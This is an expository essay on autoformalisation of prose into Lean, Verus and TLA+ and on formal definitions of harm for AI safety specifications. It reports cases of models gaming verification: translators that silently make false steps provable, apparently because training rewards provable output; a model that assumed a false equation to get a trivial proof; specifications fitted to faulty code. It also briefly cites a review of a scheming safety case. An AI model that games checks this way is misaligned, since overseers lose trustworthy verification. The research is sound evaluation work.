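Alperen Keles, a software testing researcher, is optimistic about formal verification. But in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles argues that people should stop saying "formally verified software", which suggests that the whole program is correct, and always name the property that was verified. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, for which engineers can write exact requirements, and a user interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. Most of the harms that worry AI safety researchers involve people, so they are more like the seat and harder to specify exactly.

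Keles also describes a problem that arises when proofs take little effort. When proving a kernel correct took 20 person-years, readers could assume that the team had not done all that work for a trivial property, and other researchers reviewed the work and built on it. Claude can now prove an unimportant property as readily as an important one, and Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. Readers can no longer treat the effort behind a proof as evidence that its specification is worth having, and they have far more specifications to read.

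## Language models as translators from prose to formal statements

Fariba Sadri spent a summer translating 50 pages of the British Nationality Act into formal statements, and SRI's team needed 28 person-months for 70 pages of chemistry. Language models can now draft such translations. This is the strongest reply to the bottleneck argument, because it suggests that translation was the slow part of the work and that machines can take it over.

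*Autoformalisation* is the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal statements. In a typical system, a language model reads a sentence and drafts a statement in Lean. Lean compiles the draft, checking that it is grammatical and that each operation applies to the right kind of object. If the draft fails, the model reads the error message and tries again.

A draft translation can compile and still be wrong. For example, Lean can interpret every symbol in the claim that if a > b and b > c, then c > a, so the claim compiles even though it is false. A proof would show that the formal statement is true, but not that it means the same as the original sentence. The statement 0 = 0 compiles and has a very short proof, whatever sentence the model was translating. A faithful translation of a false sentence, however, should be impossible to prove.

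### A false step that becomes provable

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translators preserve mistakes. This matters when checking a language model's reasoning by formalising each step, because the purpose is to find the wrong steps. The team took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. GPT-5.2 then made a copy of each step with a small, plausible error. Three language models judged about 98% of the copies to be false, and a human audit of 219 items largely agreed.

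Each system in the test translated both versions of every step. A separate program then tried to prove each translation and also to prove its negation. This can expose two kinds of failure without anyone reading the formulas:

- *Error induction*: the step is valid, but its translation is false.
- *Silent correction*: the step is invalid, but its translation is true.

A translation can also keep the right truth value and lose the meaning. A system that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. Cornish and colleagues therefore treat their overall measure as a lower bound on unfaithfulness:

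U = ½N + ½P + F

N is the share of valid steps whose translation the prover refutes, P is the share of broken steps whose translation it proves, and F is the share of all inputs for which the system produces nothing usable. If N were 10%, P 30% and F 5%, at least 25% of the translations would be unfaithful.

In one example, the original step concerns a real number x with 3^x = 5 and concludes that 3^(x+2) = 45. This is right, because 3^(x+2) = 3^x × 3² = 5 × 9. The altered step concludes 51 instead. Kimina, a small model trained for autoformalisation, translated the altered step as:

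for every natural number x, IF 3^x = 5, THEN 3^(x+2) = 51.

In the real numbers, x is about 1.46, but no natural number satisfies the condition, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. The implication therefore has no counterexample, and Lean accepts a proof of it. The same proof would work if the conclusion were 52, or 0 = 1. Someone comparing the numbers with the original would miss the error, because only the type of x changed. When Kimina translated the correct step, it made x a real number. Rozier's vacuity check should catch this error.

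The four specialised systems in the test, Kimina, Goedel, Herald and StepFun, all silently corrected errors at high rates. Goedel was the best at translating valid steps, and on the three harder sets of problems it was also the most likely to repair broken ones. Cornish and colleagues suspect this comes from training that rewards correct Lean that a prover can prove, since repairing a false sentence is one way to earn that reward. When they replaced GPT-5.2's errors with mechanical ones, such as changing a number or swapping an operator, another 9 to 11 percentage points of Goedel's translations on the harder sets went from refuted to proved. They think the cruder errors were easier to spot and repair, though some of the rise may come from mechanical changes that left the step true, such as turning "17 is odd" into "13 is odd".

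The other four systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen Plus and GPT-5.2, were general-purpose models and corrected far fewer errors. Claude and Gemini had a lower overall bound than Goedel on every set of problems. The general-purpose models are also much larger than the specialised systems, and the researchers had explicitly told them not to correct mistakes, giving them a false sum to copy as an example. Some of their advantage may therefore come from the instruction, which would be good news, because an instruction is easy to add. But the instruction did not always work. One incorrect step calculated a customer's change as the amount paid *plus* the total cost. Claude added this false equation as an assumption and then stated it as the conclusion, so the proof was trivial. GPT-5.2 wrote the theorem 12 = 12 for a step that said a 13-unit line segment was 12 units long.

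Real mistakes in a proof, like artificial ones, make an unfaithful translation more likely. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari et al., 2026) presents a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean, checks them and explains the result in English. Experts judged that, across 23 sessions with students from a linear algebra course, the tool unfaithfully translated 2% of the correct steps and 18% of the incorrect ones. The most common cause was a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, which left two matrices whose sizes did not match. The faulty product would not compile in Lean, so the model kept revising the statement until it compiled. This fixed the student's mistake, even though the model's instructions were to preserve the student's meaning.

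### What compiling hides

Compiler feedback is still useful. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps, using 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly sampled statements. The table shows how well GPT-5.2 translated with different tools.

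| Tools | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| Error messages, search, and drafts from a specialised model | 198 | 131 | 67 |

With error messages, GPT-5.2 produced almost three times as many faithful translations, but the judges rejected 67 of the 149 additional statements that compiled. The agent with all the tools compiled 87.2% of the statements, and the judges accepted 57.7%. Human reviewers read all of the agent's 67 rejected translations and confirmed 54 as real errors.

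One of those errors depends on a convention in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The textbook states that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses, and it assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Mathlib assigns every matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions in the Lean version but does not contain the identity, so the translated theorem is false even though every symbol in it looks right.

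Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whose translations compiled for 94% and 96% of the statements at the first attempt and without tools. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements for each model, compared with 21% for its own unaided translations. A review by two newer models classed only 4 of the 54 rejections as translation errors and attributed the rest to the judge or to defects in the textbook statements. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was partly reviewing its own translations. But Lean also proved the equivalence of nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, which is evidence of errors by the judge that does not depend on a reviewer. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the two models' full error rate is unknown. Both models may also have seen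 the textbooks in training.

### Specifications for programs

For software, the translator has to state which inputs a program must handle and which outputs are correct. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and asked for specifications in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. They illustrate the possible errors with a simple task in which the program must return the first position of a number k in a sorted list, counting from zero, or −1 if k is absent.

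| Faulty specification | A test that exposes it | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Every number must exceed the one before | Rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Does not cover lists with repeats |
| The list only has to have the stated length | Accepts 3, 2, 3 as sorted input | A correct program may fail verification |
| The answer must be a position that holds k | Rejects −1 when k is 24 | No program can comply when k is absent |
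| Any position that holds k will do | Accepts position 3 for k = 20, though position 1 is the first | A wrong program can pass |

The first and last errors are the most dangerous, because they make verification easier, like the missing clauses in the sorting specification.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Two other leading models managed 51% and 58%, and models with downloadable weights managed 22% to 26%, often because their specifications did not compile. These models are several generations behind the best of late 2026, so the rates are probably out of date, but specifications may remain harder for models to write than ordinary programs. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. Understanding the problem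 was therefore not the main difficulty. A specification is harder to write because it has to exclude every wrong answer, while a program only has to produce a right one.

Models can also base a specification on the code they are shown instead of the requirement. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines models given a written requirement and a program that violates it. The models wrote a valid specification consistent with the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Specifications that let the faulty program pass verification were less common than ones that made it fail. In the cases where the program passed, the model had more often fitted the specification to the faulty code than simply made it too weak.

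Whole systems are harder than single functions. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, asked models to describe eleven real systems in TLA+, the language that Antithesis used for Raft. Their benchmark checks in turn whether the description is valid TLA+, whether it runs, whether it can reproduce recorded behaviour of the real system, and whether it has the properties that the system should have. Claude Sonnet 4 got these scores on a spinlock, which lets only one part of a program use a resource at a time, and on etcd's version of Raft:

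| | Spinlock | etcd | etcd, with the code translated statement by statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid TLA+ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Runs without errors | 100% | 25% | 67% |
| Matches the real system | 100% | 8% | 15% |
| Has the required properties | 100% | 69% | 92% |

The last column is the most worrying because the description had 92% of the properties that etcd should have but matched only 15% of what the code does. Those properties are therefore poor evidence about etcd.

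daily.dev's *Can LLMs Model Real World Systems in TLA+?*, a summary of a later post by the SysMoBench team, gives averages for leading models of nearly 100% on syntax, about 46% on matching the code and about 41% on the required properties. It attributes the errors to models reciting textbook protocols, as Tolmach and Klaus reported for Raft. It also notes that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform significantly better. This is plausible, because an agent can run the system and compare.

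### When the text leaves something out

Sometimes a sentence doesn't contain all the information needed to translate it. A well-known linear algebra textbook states a theorem about "V", which it defined much earlier as a vector space over either the real or the complex numbers. A published collection of Lean statements included a version that covered only the complex case. The experts who compiled the collection had accepted this version, and a later group of experts found the error.

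*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithAlign, a benchmark for this problem. Each of its 460 items contains a mathematical statement, the surrounding text it depends on, and its translation into Lean. A model has to match phrases in the text with parts of the Lean code and mark each match as faithful or not. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 93% accuracy across faithful and unfaithful items when judging only whether the translation as a whole was faithful. But it found every defect in just 34% of the unfaithful items, and in 4.5% of those with more than one defect. Someone who repaired only the defects it reported would usually still have an unfaithful translation.

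In a companion set of 146 items, Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding text. For 85 of them, the right verdict became "undecidable", because one reasonable reading made the translation faithful and another made it unfaithful. GPT-6 Astra gave that verdict 28% of the time, the best result of the eight models tested. Otherwise it picked one reading and judged the translation by it. Lack of mathematical skill was not the cause, since the model judged about 97% of the faithful versions and all of the unfaithful ones correctly when the researchers supplied the missing text for each reading.

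### How to check a translation

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation into prose | Changes that someone who cannot read Lean would notice | Details that the prose leaves out, such as the type of x |
| Comparing independent translations | A slip in one of them | A misreading they share |
| Test cases | Wrong verdicts on known examples | Anything the examples do not cover |
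| Proving consequences | Statements that are too strong, too weak or empty | Differences of convention that affect no consequence |
| Human review | A mismatch with what people wanted | Subtle errors, especially in large quantities |

Back-translation is an old idea. MYCIN's builders used it to show doctors the rules they had typed. In LeanSide, the model that translates the Lean statement back into English doesn't see the student's original proof, so it can't repeat the student's words. None of the students knew enough Lean to write a proof, but they agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps and 87% of the faithful ones. In three cases they missed an unfaithful translation, usually because Lean had proved it and the tool had marked the step green.

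Software can compare two translations by trying to prove that each implies the other. Zhang and colleagues did this for 183 pairs that their judges had accepted. They proved 113 pairs equivalent, including 67 in which the two versions were written differently. For the other 70, the search ended without an answer, which could mean that the statements differ or that the prover was too weak. When the translators are language models, agreement is also weaker evidence that a translation is correct, because different models tend to make the same errors.

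Agarwal and colleagues got their clearest results from test cases, many of which were "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. When asked to judge its own specifications, GPT-5.3 Codex approved 49 of 191 that had failed a test. A failed test is hard to dispute, whereas a passed one covers only a single case. *VerusEval* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that neither a model's opinion nor textual similarity can establish a logical relation between a specification and a trusted one.

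Proving a translation's consequences can check more than testing can. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) have a language model list statements that should follow from the original sentence, statements that should imply it, and statements that should do neither. Software then checks whether the formal version has the same relations to those statements. Checking only what follows would miss a formal version that is too strong, because it would still have all the expected consequences. On their benchmark of 2,183 pairs, the method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones. A language model acting as judge caught 63% of the unfaithful translations, and checking only whether the translation compiled caught 41%. However, another model has to formalise the expected consequences, and a mistranslation at that stage can cause the method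 to reject a faithful translation or accept an unfaithful one.

Researchers measure the other checks against human review, but human review is not very consistent. Zhang and colleagues' three reviewers scored the faulty matrix theorem 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. In two other cases, most reviewers approved a translation, but the newer models found an error in it that Lean confirmed. One of those translations had dropped the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

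### The cost of drafting and the cost of validation

Drafting has become cheap. Agarwal and colleagues allowed each model $2.50 and 75 minutes per specification, whereas the Halo teams spent about $10,000 per page of chemistry. A contest problem takes less work than a textbook page, but the difference in cost is far larger than the difference in difficulty. Better models also need fewer attempts, as the rise from 21% to 83% on the textbook statements shows.

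Validation still takes expert time. Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating FaithAlign, or two to three hours per item. They marked every phrase and collected the relevant context, so a simple verdict would take much less time. Adding etcd to SysMoBench took one author four days, mostly spent making the software record its behavior. The Verus benchmark has an average of 234 test cases per problem. These took little work to obtain because Codeforces and its contestants had already produced them, whereas a new safety requirement has no similar stock of tests.

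There is good evidence that machines can take over part of this work. The two newer models in Zhang and colleagues' study found 47 of the 57 translation errors that a majority of human reviewers had confirmed. Where two human reviewers agreed, the models matched them 84% to 91% of the time, while the third reviewer matched them 77% to 84% of the time. For textbook mathematics, then, machine review is already about as reliable as review by one more person. None of these studies tracked how the hours people spend on each validated specification change from one generation of models to the next, so there is no good estimate of how fast that time is falling.

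Better translators also increase the share of a judge's rejections that are false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, that figure falls to 8%. People still cannot ignore the rejections, because small error rates add up in a large specification. If each of 200 definitions has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about 13%.

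Machines have improved most at comparing a formal statement with a text that settles its meaning. The FaithAlign results suggest that they are much worse at noticing when the text does not settle it. For 52 of the 85 undecidable items, GPT-6 Astra judged both readings correctly once it had the missing text, but without that text it gave a definite verdict in all three attempts. An engineer who relied on those verdicts would not have learned that they needed to ask the author what the text meant.

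## Formal definitions of harm

Engineers can define "never crashes" once and use it for thousands of programs. An equally reusable definition of harm would make safety specifications much easier to write. Computer scientists have tried to write one since the 1990s, and their attempts differ mainly in how much they leave for the person applying the definition to decide.

### A first law for software agents

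Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, started from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. One of their examples is a software agent that someone has told to free up disk space. It does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. To prevent this, they proposed two kinds of constraint:

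- *dont-disturb(C)*: IF C holds at the start, THEN C still holds after every action.
- *restore(C)*: IF C holds at the start, THEN C holds again after the last action, UNLESS the user's goal requires otherwise.

For the disk, C might be "file f is on a backup tape or still exists". The agent may then delete only files that have a backup. If a plan would delete a file without a backup, the agent can copy the file to tape first or look for another plan. A *restore* constraint suits less important matters, such as compressing files again after searching them. The user's orders override *restore* but not *dont-disturb*.

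Neither constraint mentions harm. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent an explicit model of harm, such as a *utility function*, which assigns each state of the world a number for how good it is. But the agent would then have to find the best plan, which might mean examining every possible one. Making the agent prove that each action was harmless also took too much computation. They therefore left it to people to list the conditions worth protecting.

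Such a list is easy to enforce and cannot contradict itself, since an agent that does nothing satisfies every constraint. It is also easy to evade. An agent that empties a file instead of deleting it satisfies the backup constraint, because the file still exists. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. They did not solve the part of Asimov's rule about inaction. An agent that tried to prevent all harm might spend its time looking for dangers instead of working, and they expected users to find it extremely annoying.

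### Causal models

A *dont-disturb* constraint compares the world before and after an action, but this is often the wrong comparison. A patient may get worse under a doctor's care because of the disease, even if the doctor slowed the decline. Many philosophers therefore compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the *counterfactual comparative account*, which holds that an event harms someone overall if it makes things go worse for them than they otherwise would have gone.

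Computing what would have happened requires a *structural causal model*. This is a set of variables, some fixed from outside and the rest determined by equations. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give the example of a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead on a highway. Its safety standard gives the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is hurt, though less badly than he would have been in the crash. In a simplified version of their model:

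- C = 1 if there is a stationary car ahead. This is fixed from outside.
- F = C. The car steers into the fence whenever there is an obstacle.
- H = 1 if C = 1 and F = 0. Without the swerve, the car hits the obstacle.
- O, Bob's outcome, is 0 if H = 1, 0.5 if F = 1, and 1 if neither happens.

An *intervention* replaces one equation with a chosen value and leaves the others unchanged. Setting F to 0 makes H = 1 and O = 0. Bob would have been worse off without the swerve, so the swerve did not harm him under the counterfactual account.

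### Harm as falling below a default

Beckers and colleagues add two ingredients to the counterfactual account. One is a *default utility* d, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. The other is a more refined notion of cause, which Halpern had developed earlier. Suppose someone took action x and the outcome was o. The action harmed a person if there is an alternative action x′ for which two clauses hold:

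- **H1.** The outcome was worse than the default: u(o) < d.
- **H2.** Taking x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′.

It *strictly* harmed the person if a third clause also holds for the same alternative:

- **H3.** The outcome was no better than what x′ would really have led to.

In the second clause, "caused" is broader than "would not have happened otherwise". When testing an alternative, an analyst may hold other variables at their actual values. In Bob's case, the car never hit the obstacle, so H was 0. If the analyst sets F to 0 but holds H at 0, Bob is unhurt and O = 1, so the swerve caused his injury. If the default is an unhurt Bob, then H1 and H2 hold and the car harmed him. H3 fails because he would have hit the obstacle without the swerve, so the harm was not strict. The manufacturer can argue that the car harmed Bob but was right to do so.

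Bob disagrees because he thinks he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding "alert Bob" to the model as a third option makes the harm strict. The verdict therefore depends on which options the modeller includes. In another of the paper's examples, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her from a river. The rescue did not harm Betty if the only alternative in the model is leaving her to drown, but if the model also includes a rescue without a broken arm, Veronica's rescue may have harmed her, depending on the default.

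Beckers and colleagues aim to show precisely where the two sides in such disputes disagree, not to settle the disputes. They argue that people cannot debate properly until they have made the causal structure explicit. Showing where the sides disagree is a reasonable aim for a court, which can hear both after an accident, but a car's designers have to choose one causal model beforehand.

### How much harm, and to how many

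Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, a paper they later expanded, turn the yes-or-no definition into an amount. For each better outcome o′ that an alternative would have caused, they calculate:

harm = min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)

The harm is the largest such value, or zero if none is positive. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so d = 0.2. If Alice has only $5 and leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because she could not have given more than $5. If she has $30 and leaves $1, the harm is 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19. Any tip of $20 or more causes no harm, even if she could have afforded more. This suits a safety specification, which needs a standard that a system can fully meet.

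Beckers and colleagues show that expected harm, the sum of each possible amount of harm multiplied by its probability, can conflict with how people behave. In one example, a car that drives at the speed limit has a fatal accident once in a million trips, and a car that drives at 80% of the limit has one half as often. With the utilities they chose, the faster car's expected harm is at least 0.5 per trip and the slower car's is about 0.1, yet most people prefer the faster car. The definition can match this preference if the modeller adds a weighting function that treats very small probabilities as zero.

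Such a function may describe drivers accurately, but a manufacturer that put it in a safety specification would approve twice as many deaths. Beckers and colleagues suspect that the weighting partly reflects values people would endorse, such as the freedom to drive, and they let policy-makers decide how closely to follow it.

The definition covers many people by adding up the harm to each person, then adding a penalty α if the average harm in any protected group exceeds the average for everyone by more than β. Suppose a policy causes one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a city of 100,000. The average is 0.01. If all 1,000 live in a neighbourhood of 2,000 people that is listed as a protected group, the average there is 0.5, and the penalty applies if β is less than 0.49. Someone has to choose α and β and list the protected groups in advance.

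### Two drugs with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, stay closer to the counterfactual account. They compare an action with a *default action*, written ā, instead of a default level of well-being. If someone took action a and the outcome was y, the harm was:

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced. P is the probability that it would have produced y\*, given what actually happened, and U is the person's utility. The maximum counts only the cases in which the default would have been better. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. (The full formula also includes circumstances that the action cannot affect.)

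Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Drug 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Drug 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive, yet Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer drug 1.

Their model gives each patient three independent traits. Half of the patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to drug 1, and 20% are allergic to drug 2. A patient on drug 1 dies only if they are resistant and not robust, and such a patient would have died anyway, so drug 1 harms nobody. A patient on drug 2 dies if they are allergic, and half of the allergic patients are robust. Therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all patients given drug 2 die when they would have lived without it.

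Drug 2 also saves more patients who would have died, 40% of all patients compared with 30% for drug 1. Subtracting harm from benefit gives 30% for both, which is the improvement in survival. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. A system that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two drugs. They have it maximise U − λh instead, where λ is a *harm aversion* that someone chooses, and any λ above zero makes it prefer drug 1.

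They applied the same rule to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on clinical trials. A dose slightly below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect. This is a practical success for a formal definition, since comparing average outcomes would have led to the higher dose.

### The default decides which drug is harmful

Richens and colleagues chose "no treatment" as the default for the two drugs. Applying their formula to the same patients with other defaults gives these results:

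| Default action | Harmed by no treatment | Harmed by drug 1 | Harmed by drug 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Drug 1 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Drug 2 | 40% | 16% | 0% |

If drug 2 is the standard treatment and therefore the default, drug 1 becomes the harmful one. The patients, drugs and formula are the same in every row.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues get different figures for the same example. They treat being cured as the default, since effective drugs exist, and compare each choice with every alternative. On their analysis, drug 2 harms 20% of patients, because it is the actual cause of every death among those who take it. Drug 1 harms the 16% who die on it but would have survived on drug 2.

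They object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, and so does better than one that uses drug 2. This is a serious objection to any rule that only minimises harm, such as a specification consisting only of "cause no harm". It is weaker against Richens and colleagues, who subtract harm from utility. They would score no treatment at 0.5 and drug 2 at 0.8 − 0.1λ, so drug 2 scores higher as long as λ is below 3.

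Richens and colleagues defend a free choice of default by comparing it to the choice of control group in a medical trial. A drug's effectiveness can only be measured against some alternative, and the definition of effectiveness does not determine which one. They argue that a question about harm usually implies its own comparison. When guidelines call for drug 1 and a doctor gives nothing, people who ask whether the doctor harmed the patient are comparing the outcome with giving drug 1. They would not make that comparison for a passer-by with no duty of care. Beckers and colleagues also consider the flexible default an advantage, because it can represent a dispute about harm, such as whether a doctor who ends a suffering patient's life has harmed the patient, as a disagreement about the default.

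Both defences are convincing as accounts of what people mean by harm, but they are less helpful for writing a specification. Someone asking about a particular case can tell which comparison fits because they know the circumstances, while the author of a specification has to choose defaults for cases that have not happened yet.

### What a trial cannot measure

A clinical trial would show that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive on either drug. It would not show which drug kills people who would otherwise have lived, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Based on these survival rates alone, either drug could harm anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. The figures of 0% and 10% also depend on the causal model's information about resistance and allergy.

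Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest using the upper bound when nobody knows the model. That is safe, but it would treat the two drugs as equally harmful and lose the distinction the definition was meant to capture. In a similar debate in medicine, Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that doctors should give extra weight to the probability of harm, while Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the usual practice of treating whenever the average effect is positive.

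Richens and colleagues prove that training an AI system on feedback from people who penalise harmful choices does not, in general, prevent it from causing needless harm. Under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes leads to needless harm in some changed environment, even if the system is retrained there. This is because two environments can produce identical statistics even though different actions cause the harm in each, so an objective based on those statistics cannot be right in both. The theorem does not establish how often such environments occur.

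### Hard cases

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the simple counterfactual account implies that Alice did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues conclude that Alice did harm him, because they hold fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing, and Bob would then still have his clubs without Alice's theft. Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion by ignoring the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. Their method lets the analyst choose which causal paths to count, and Beckers and colleagues object that this gives too much freedom to tailor the result.

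The case is harder when two people each put a lethal dose of poison in the same cup. Removing either dose would not save the victim, and holding the other facts fixed does not help, because both doses were in the cup. By the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the two poisonings together harmed the victim but neither did so alone. The formula of Richens and colleagues also assigns zero harm to each poisoner separately. A specification that required each AI agent to cause no harm could therefore permit two agents to jointly cause a harm that it would forbid either to cause alone, unless it also covered their joint actions.

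Default utilities were designed for cases of *failing to help*. If Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, yet few people would call this harm. Setting the default at "no clubs" gives the right answer, that Robin is not harmed. If Robin is a caddy who has received new clubs every season for years, a higher default is more plausible, and keeping the clubs harms him. Likewise, an unpaid tip harms the waiter where waiters depend on tips for income, as in the United States, but not where nobody expects one.

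Richens and colleagues found a variation that poses a problem for a default utility. Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have done if he had been holding a club. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default must be higher than Bob's well-being after it. But then Alice also counts as harming Bob, because giving him a club would have prevented the robbery. A default action avoids this problem, since Alice's default is to keep her clubs. Beckers and colleagues give a counterexample to default actions. A doctor prescribes the standard medicine, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default action is to prescribe the standard medicine, the doctor followed the default and so caused no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the right comparison is with giving no medicine.

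*Harm that prevents worse harm* is difficult to define formally because two cases can have the same causal structure but need different verdicts. In one story, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Richens and colleagues give both stories the same equations and utilities, but think that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. They get this result by counting only the direct effect of the theft but the total effect of the shot. By the other definition, with the best outcome as the default, Alice harmed Bob in both stories but strictly harmed him in neither. Someone therefore has to distinguish the stories using a judgement that is not in the equations.

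Neither definition mentions consent. Suppose a surgeon amputates an infected leg to save the life of a patient who agreed to it, then does the same to a patient who refused. If both patients recover equally well, the variables for treatment and health have the same values in both cases. A modeller can add a variable for consent and have refusal lower the second patient's utility or change the default, but the definitions don't require this. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin instead connects harm with conditions that cut people off from what they will for themselves. Her account fits the refused amputation better, but a formal version would need a model of the patient's will.

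Whether *risk without injury* counts as harm depends on when someone assesses it. A drunk driver who narrowly misses a child has not lowered the child's well-being, so by both definitions the driver did no harm, although the expected harm beforehand was positive. Philosophers disagree about whether the risk was itself a harm. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* mentions a view on which people may owe compensation for imposing a risk even if they harmed nobody. A safety specification does not have to settle this, because it can limit expected harm before the system acts, but it does need to define how much expected harm is too much.

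### Bradley's objection

After reviewing attempts to define harm, the philosopher Ben Bradley concluded in 2012 that the notion is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that moral theory should replace it with better-behaved notions. He thought the most serious problems were *preemption*, as in the case of the second thief, and failing to help.

Hanna replied in defence of the counterfactual account. In *Harm* (2015), Rabenberg rejected several existing accounts but made a modest case for another. Daniel Immerman proposed a new baseline for comparison in 2022, but *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* argues that this baseline fails when someone performs several actions at once. According to *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, the two main kinds of account, counterfactual accounts and those based on causing bad states, are probably both false.

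Beckers and colleagues think that their definition handles the examples in this literature, including the two that troubled Bradley most. But Richens and colleagues soon found a new example that it gets wrong. A soldier is drowning, and an officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. The soldier would have died either way. Under the definition, however, an analyst may hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so by the definition the officer harmed the soldier. Bradley's pessimism about finding a definition that fits every case therefore still looks justified.

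A safety specification can err on the side of caution, however, so it doesn't need to fit every case. The drowning soldier is a false alarm, in which the definition counts too much as harm. A specification can tolerate only so many false alarms, because sometimes every option counts as harm. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, someone must choose which of two children will live. If the default is that both live, their definition counts either choice as harm, so a rule that forbids all harm would be impossible to follow.

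Bradley's own remedy, replacing harm with several more manageable concepts, may also suit engineers better than philosophers. Death, lost money and deleted files are all easier to define than harm. Weld and Etzioni made the same kind of replacement when they listed conditions to protect.

### Rules that avoid defining harm

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a written argument that an AI model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers looked for thresholds in existing rules. New York's RAISE Act sets its threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. The severe level on a British security agency's scale starts at 101 deaths. The reviewers settled on more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties, or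 over $1 billion in economic losses.

Anyone can check these proxies after an incident, but an accident that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under the New York law and less than "severe" under the reviewers' definition. The reviewers had to choose a threshold themselves, even though it determined what the safety argument had to show.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) says that no agreed list of harms exists and offers a structured taxonomy based on several ethical theories. The taxonomy also records who suffers each harm, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. It could help specification writers notice omissions, though each entry would still need a formal definition.

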